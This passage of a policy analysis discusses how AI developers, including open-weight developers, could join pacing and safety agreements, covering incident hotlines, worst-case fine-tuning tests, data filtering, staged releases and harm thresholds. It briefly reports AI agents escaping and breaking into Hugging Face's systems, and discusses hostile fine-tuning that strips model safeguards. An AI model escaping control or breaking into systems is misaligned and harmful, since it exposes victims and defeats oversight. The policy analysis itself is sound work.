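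A hotline requires little trust, because a country that receives a false or late warning is hardly worse off than one that receives none. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into systems in the other, a warning could keep the victim from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

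A more basic problem, according to Lee and Hedlin, is that the governments may have nothing to report. No federal law specifically requires American developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states require this, but bills to create a national duty have stalled in Congress, and the White House accord does not include one. The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, so it is poorly placed to find incidents on its own.

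OpenAI's staff took several days to notice the breach at Hugging Face. If the models had broken into a Chinese company instead, the Chinese government might have found them before the US government knew they were American. Developers in both countries could make the hotline more useful without waiting for a law, by promising to report any escape to their own government within a day of discovering it.

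## Terms on which open-model developers could join

A hotline for accidents does not limit how fast anyone's models improve, but a slowdown does, and it would not last long if it left out open-model developers. For illustration, say open models are four months behind closed ones, and closed-model developers agree to halve their pace while open-model developers continue at the old one. The gap then shrinks by half a month of progress, measured at the old pace, every month, so open models catch up in 4 / 0.5 = 8 months.

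Open-model developers might slow down too, because some of their progress comes from learning from closed models. If half of it does, that half slows with the closed models, and their speed falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. They then gain only a quarter of a month on the closed models each month and need 16 months to catch up.

In the first case, the closed-model developers take eight months to reach a level they would otherwise have reached in four, and by then open models have reached it too. The agreement has delayed that level by four months, the same length as the closed-model developers' initial lead. Stopping completely would not delay it any longer, because open models would then catch up in four months. In the second case, the delay is eight months. The closed-model developers can extend the delay only by holding open-model developers back, for example through chip controls and action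 against distillation, or by persuading them to take part.

### How far behind open models are

The four-month lag is close to several recent measurements. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a 4.4-month gap in September based on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

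Other measures show a longer lag. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber abilities, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably more accurate, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.

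The table shows how long open models would take to catch up on each measure if closed-model developers halved their pace.

| Measure | Current lag | Open progress is independent | Half of it depends on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall ability | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability | 6–7 months | 12–14 months | 24–28 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 16–20 months | 32–40 months |

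The lag may also be shrinking again. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that Moonshot's latest model had matched an American closed model within 93 days. The model still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

Most people cannot run the best open models on their own machines. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 AI chips for serving it. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model on the index Mozilla used. An attacker with one computer is therefore much more than four months behind. But a pacing agreement still has to account for the best open model, because a well-funded company or government can run it.

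### Why the usual promises fit badly

Closed-model developers usually promise to watch for misuse, improve their safeguards and withdraw a model that proves dangerous, but a developer cannot do any of this for weights that other people have downloaded. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally damaged a model's safety training while adapting it, and ordinary tests often missed the damage. A coalition that required the usual promises would exclude open-model developers or invite them to make promises they could not keep.

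Open-model developers can make some promises more credibly than their closed rivals because nobody can publish a model in secret. If a developer promises to withhold its weights until outside testers have reported, everyone will know the day it breaks that promise. Rivals would need an embedded evaluator to learn whether a closed-model developer had kept a similar promise about internal use. But an open-model developer cannot undo a release, so its most useful promises are about what it does beforehand.

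### Testing the worst version of a model

Since other people can retrain an open model, its developer needs to know how dangerous they could make it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The retrained model still did worse in both than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. In biology, the retrained model was perhaps slightly more capable than the other open models of the time. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release the models.

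OpenAI had earlier delayed the release, citing safety, so the process had a commercial cost. A developer also needs specialists and computing power for such a study. Thinking Machines Lab has nevertheless done something similar for its open model Inkling. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a study of the worst that fine-tuning could bring out, internal tests, and early access for four outside organisations. FAR.AI tested whether the model helped with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users.

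Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add much risk beyond what existing open models posed. That comparison is reasonable for one model, since an attacker who cannot get Inkling will use another. It works badly as a general rule because each release raises the level against which developers judge the next. Suppose developers consider a new model acceptable if it is no more than 5% more dangerous than the best existing one. After 15 releases at that limit, the most dangerous open model would be about twice as dangerous as at the start, although every developer had followed the rule. Thinking Machines calls the comparison important but insufficient, and also considered whether Inkling was easier to use for harm. A fixed limit, like the one OpenAI had for high risk, would prevent the steady increase.

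A developer may also do the hostile training less skilfully than an attacker would a year later, with better software and more time. A coalition could partly make up for this by requiring a safety margin, so that a model that came close to the limit would fail.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Safeguards are much harder to remove if the model never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text largely failed to teach the models the missing knowledge. They were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing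 power for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is the most encouraging result for open-model developers so far, and the direct cost is small. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. They were also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times as large. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge itself.

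Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. A model can write excellent software without knowing much about dangerous viruses, but the skills needed to find a flaw in a program are close to those needed to fix it. A developer that removed those skills would sell a worse programming tool. Filtering biology also makes a model less useful to vaccine researchers, who need some of the same knowledge a terrorist would.

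A newer technique could reduce that drawback. AE Studio (2026), an American company that worked with Anthropic on the method, describes training a model to store some dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, in separate modules. The developer removes those modules before publishing the weights. Simulated attackers failed to train the knowledge back in. The developer can keep the complete model for approved users, such as a vaccine laboratory.

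Modular training is also much cheaper than filtering for a developer that wants several versions. Three kinds of dangerous knowledge can be included or left out in eight combinations, and filtering would require a separate training run for each. AE Studio reports that a single modular model performed as well as separately trained ones at every size the researchers tried. However, the developer must decide which knowledge is dangerous before training starts, so it cannot use the method to fix a danger it discovers later. It must also protect the complete model from theft as carefully as a closed-model developer would.

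Outsiders would struggle to confirm that a developer had used either method, because tests on published weights cannot prove that dangerous knowledge is absent. Publishing the training data would help. Ai2, an American nonprofit that releases its data and code along with its weights, reported in September that the company Goodfire had used them to trace a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Few developers are that open. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla counted disclosed enough about its data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A developer unwilling to publish its data could show it to an independent auditor.

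### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a model through its own monitored service before publishing the weights, so that it can still withdraw the model if testers or early users find a serious danger. Thinking Machines proposes steps such as a monitored service, fine-tuning on the developer's own computers, and early access for approved defenders. At each step, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supported.

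Moonshot did something like this with Kimi K3 in July, though it may not have intended it as a safety measure. The model became available as an online service on 16 July, and the weights followed on 26 July (News Anyway, *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion*, 2026). On 23 July, British and American government testers published their findings on the model's hacking ability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

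Two governments assessed a Chinese open model before anyone could download it, without any treaty. But Moonshot had not promised to wait for the assessment or to keep the weights private if the result was bad, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would have done with a more dangerous model. Ten days is also very little time to study hostile fine-tuning. Moonshot could turn its practice into a useful commitment by announcing, before its next launch, how long it will hold back the weights and which results would make it wait longer.

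An open-model developer that delays a release loses customers, particularly if a rival publishes first. If all developers waited the same length of time, most of that disadvantage would disappear. A two-month wait would also give defenders more time, because it would lengthen a four-month lag in downloadable models to six. The developer could still use the unreleased model internally during those two months, so its own research would not slow. That internal use would be hidden from outsiders, and the proposed US–China working group could not inspect it either.

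### Licences, tools and incident reports

The largest open models need so much hardware that many customers use them through hosting companies. Together AI and Modal offered Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. A hosting company can watch for misuse, suspend a customer and replace a faulty version, much as a closed-model developer can. Open-model developers could therefore promise to require the larger hosts to take these measures.

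Some open-model developers already have contracts that they could extend. Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open models, explains in the lecture *Open Language Models* that Moonshot and Meta require a separate agreement from hosting services with more than $20 million in revenue. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires companies above a $10 billion threshold to undergo a security review. DeepSeek and Alibaba use the most permissive licences, which set no such conditions.

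A developer that puts conditions on using its model may lose users to one that does not. Courts have not ruled on many of these conditions, and criminals with enough chips to run the model will ignore them. The conditions would still cover large commercial services, and the developer would learn about misuse it would otherwise miss.

Sharing tools and reports is the least demanding commitment discussed here. The Open Secure AI Alliance already shares security software. Researchers from different organizations also work together on safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), for example, has contributors from Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute. Open-model developers could agree to tell one another when someone defeats a safeguard, since the same weakness may exist in several models. A report cannot fix copies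 that users have already downloaded, but it can help other developers avoid the same mistake. Members should share the details privately at first so that they don't give attackers instructions.

### One limit for open and closed models

A promise to test a model is of little use unless the coalition defines what counts as failing. Anthropic's proposal to test every sufficiently capable model would settle which models need testing, but members could still disagree about how to treat open and closed models that prove equally capable.

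Coalition members could prohibit the release of any model above a certain level of capability. This rule would be simple, but it would give closed-model developers no credit for monitoring their users. Alternatively, members could limit the harm they expect from each model with its safeguards in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 10 units of harm and a model would do 100 if anyone could misuse it freely. Its safeguards would then have to prevent at least 90 units.

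- If the model is closed and monitoring prevents 92% of the harm, 8 units remain and it passes.
- If the model is open and people can remove its safeguards, all 100 units remain and it fails.
- If the model is open but its developer has kept out enough dangerous knowledge to prevent 92% of the harm, even after hostile fine-tuning, it passes with 8 units.
- If the model is closed but thieves have a 5% chance of stealing and publishing its weights, the expected harm is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 100 = 12.6 units and it fails.

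The limit on harm is the fairer rule. It gives open-model developers a way to pass and holds closed-model developers responsible for poor security, an area where most companies scored badly under the White House commitments. Its weakness is that someone has to estimate the harm, and a small difference in the estimate could change whether a developer passes. Members would need to publish the assumptions behind each decision.

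Capability is also hard to measure. Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, and the range of estimates of how far open models lag supports his view. Members could avoid some of this difficulty by setting limits for particular dangers, such as how much a model helps a beginner plan a biological attack, instead of relying on one overall score.

### Tiers, exemptions and European law

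The Centre for Future Generations proposes a tiered system in which developers may open a model further as they provide more evidence that it is safe. Public testing institutes would set the risk thresholds and describe how to test against them. For a powerful model, the developer might have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. The Centre also warns against examining closed models rigorously while giving equally capable open ones little oversight.

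A tiered system would exempt most open models. CFG found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others. A coalition gains nothing from testing the smallest ones for the ability to cause a catastrophe, and exempting them would keep universities and start-ups from seeing the coalition as a threat. However, developers might design models to stay just under the threshold. They might also use less computing power to train a model by distilling a larger one, so a threshold based only on computing power would miss some capable models.

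The EU's AI Act already exempts developers of open models from some of the documentation that other developers have to prepare, provided that the licence lets people freely use, change and share the model. The developers must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends if a model poses a systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An open-model developer then has the same duties as a closed-model developer, and must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

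The European rules are a good starting point because they depend mainly on how powerful a model is, and developers cannot avoid scrutiny by publishing the weights. The rules work less well after release. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. People can weaken a model's safeguards with far less. The original developer therefore has to consider such changes before publishing, which is another reason to include hostile fine-tuning in the standard tests. The Commission would also struggle to fine a foreign developer with no business in Europe.

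### Money for members

Safety tests burden small open-model developers most, because many of them give their models away. Governments could pay for testing and offer public computing power to developers that accept the coalition's limits. The July open letter asked for similar help but offered no restraint in return.

Such support could change a developer's decision. In the game in the first section, a developer slows down only if it thinks its partner is more than 2/3 likely to do so. If every developer that slows down receives public support worth 0.5, whatever its partner does, then slowing is worth 4.5 when the partner slows and 0.5 when it races. The required probability falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

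The money would attract companies such as Mistral and Thinking Machines more than Meta and Nvidia, which can easily afford their own tests and chips. American subsidies would not reach Chinese developers. Access to chips would be a stronger inducement for them, though it would raise the difficulties already described.

### What open-model developers want in return

Thinking Machines would accept some delay, but it wants the stages of a release to move quickly enough for defenders to learn something useful from each. It also expects developers to reconsider models they have held back, since better defences may make them safe to publish later. A coalition could meet both conditions by giving testers a deadline and reviewing each decision to withhold a model every six months. If the testers missed the deadline, the developer should get an explanation and a new date rather than an automatic right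 to publish, which would reward companies that obstructed the tests.

Other developers want a say in the rules. Mistral has complained about a few companies deciding in private what is safe, and Meta, Nvidia and xAI opposed a testing body that the leading closed-model developers had designed. They have good reason to worry, because if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google controlled the limit on harm, those three companies could choose assumptions under which their own products met the limit and most open models did not.

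The coalition could require majorities of both open-model and closed-model developers to approve any change in the thresholds. This would stop closed-model developers from dictating terms, but either group could block a necessary restriction. It would be better to give both groups influence without a veto by letting an independent board set the thresholds after hearing from them in public. Each group would have the right to a written answer.

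No terms would satisfy everyone. Lambert lists four reasons why people support open models: commercial advantage, scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and the belief that nobody should control the most powerful technologies. Companies with a commercial motive may accept subsidies or a common waiting period. Scientists could get access to models before they are published. People who fear concentrated power may accept limits if they help set them. But a coalition has little to offer people who object to any limit on principle.

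A coalition could also accept the July letter's condition that restrictions should follow demonstrated harms, provided that a laboratory demonstration counted.

### Base Labs and the Open Alignment Initiative

Base Labs is a research group within Baseten, a company that hosts AI models for businesses. In *Our research agenda*, the group promises to build "a safety stack for open-source models". It wants to remove hidden trigger words and censorship from these models and train them to follow a set of written values. This would help companies that distrust Chinese models, and Baseten would profit from their business. The plan does not mention testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

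The lab has not yet published work on the safety stack. As of 3 December, it listed six publications, all from October and November, and none with a title about safety (Base Labs, 2026). Two months is too short a time to conclude that the lab has neglected its promise. But it has published its work on better models first, and a coalition partner should wait for results before giving it credit for safety.

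Some of the lab's other plans could make a slowdown harder. It intends to produce high-quality training data so that open-model developers rely less on distilling closed models. This would address a long-standing complaint from closed-model developers. But in the example at the start of this section, open models catch up in 8 months instead of 16 if their progress no longer depends on closed ones. The lab's work would therefore make it more important to include open-model developers in the coalition.

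Base Labs' *A note from the lab* also commits the lab to "publish without exception". This commitment makes the lab's research easy to check, and few closed-model developers would match it. But it could conflict with a coalition's rules if the lab discovered an easy way to make a model dangerous. Base Labs could resolve this by adding an exception for security flaws, which most software researchers report privately before publishing.

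Hugging Face's Open Alignment Initiative should be held to a similar standard. If participants agreed in advance to test their models before publishing the weights, and to delay any that failed, the initiative would be good evidence that open-model developers can take on obligations. If it only gave them optional tools, it would add useful research, but rivals would not learn from it how any developer would behave.

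### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face would be a good place to apply shared rules on open models because so many developers already publish there. It could display test results next to each model or refuse to host untested models. A developer could still put its weights on another site, but far fewer people would find them.

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026) announced the deal on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027, so for now Hugging Face remains separate. More than 18 million people use its platform, which holds over 3 million models.

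Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had previously turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia and called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). This time Hugging Face approached Nvidia. Delangue said the company needed more resources, scale and visibility (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*). Nvidia's money could pay for better security and safety tests, which Hugging Face needs after AI agents broke into its platform in July.

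Huang promised that the platform would continue to support models from every developer and would not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep this promise, since developers who felt mistreated could leave, and the platform would lose much of its value if they left. But the announcement does not specify how long the promise will last or any penalty for breaking it.

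The promise also does not cover safety decisions. Nvidia publishes its own open models, sells chips to people who run other companies' models, and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. If Hugging Face refused to host a popular model until its developer had tested it, rivals would wonder whether Nvidia was protecting its own models or investments. If it hosted the model untested, critics would suspect that Nvidia wanted to sell more chips. Hugging Face could avoid both suspicions by letting an independent body decide which models needed tests and whether they had passed. Its Open Alignment Initiative would need similar protection to keep the trust of Nvidia's competitors.

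The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may lead to nothing. If the department did object, it could seek a court-approved settlement requiring Nvidia to keep the platform open to competitors on equal terms. Nvidia could offer such terms without waiting for a lawsuit, and could also guarantee that Hugging Face's safety staff would make their decisions independently.
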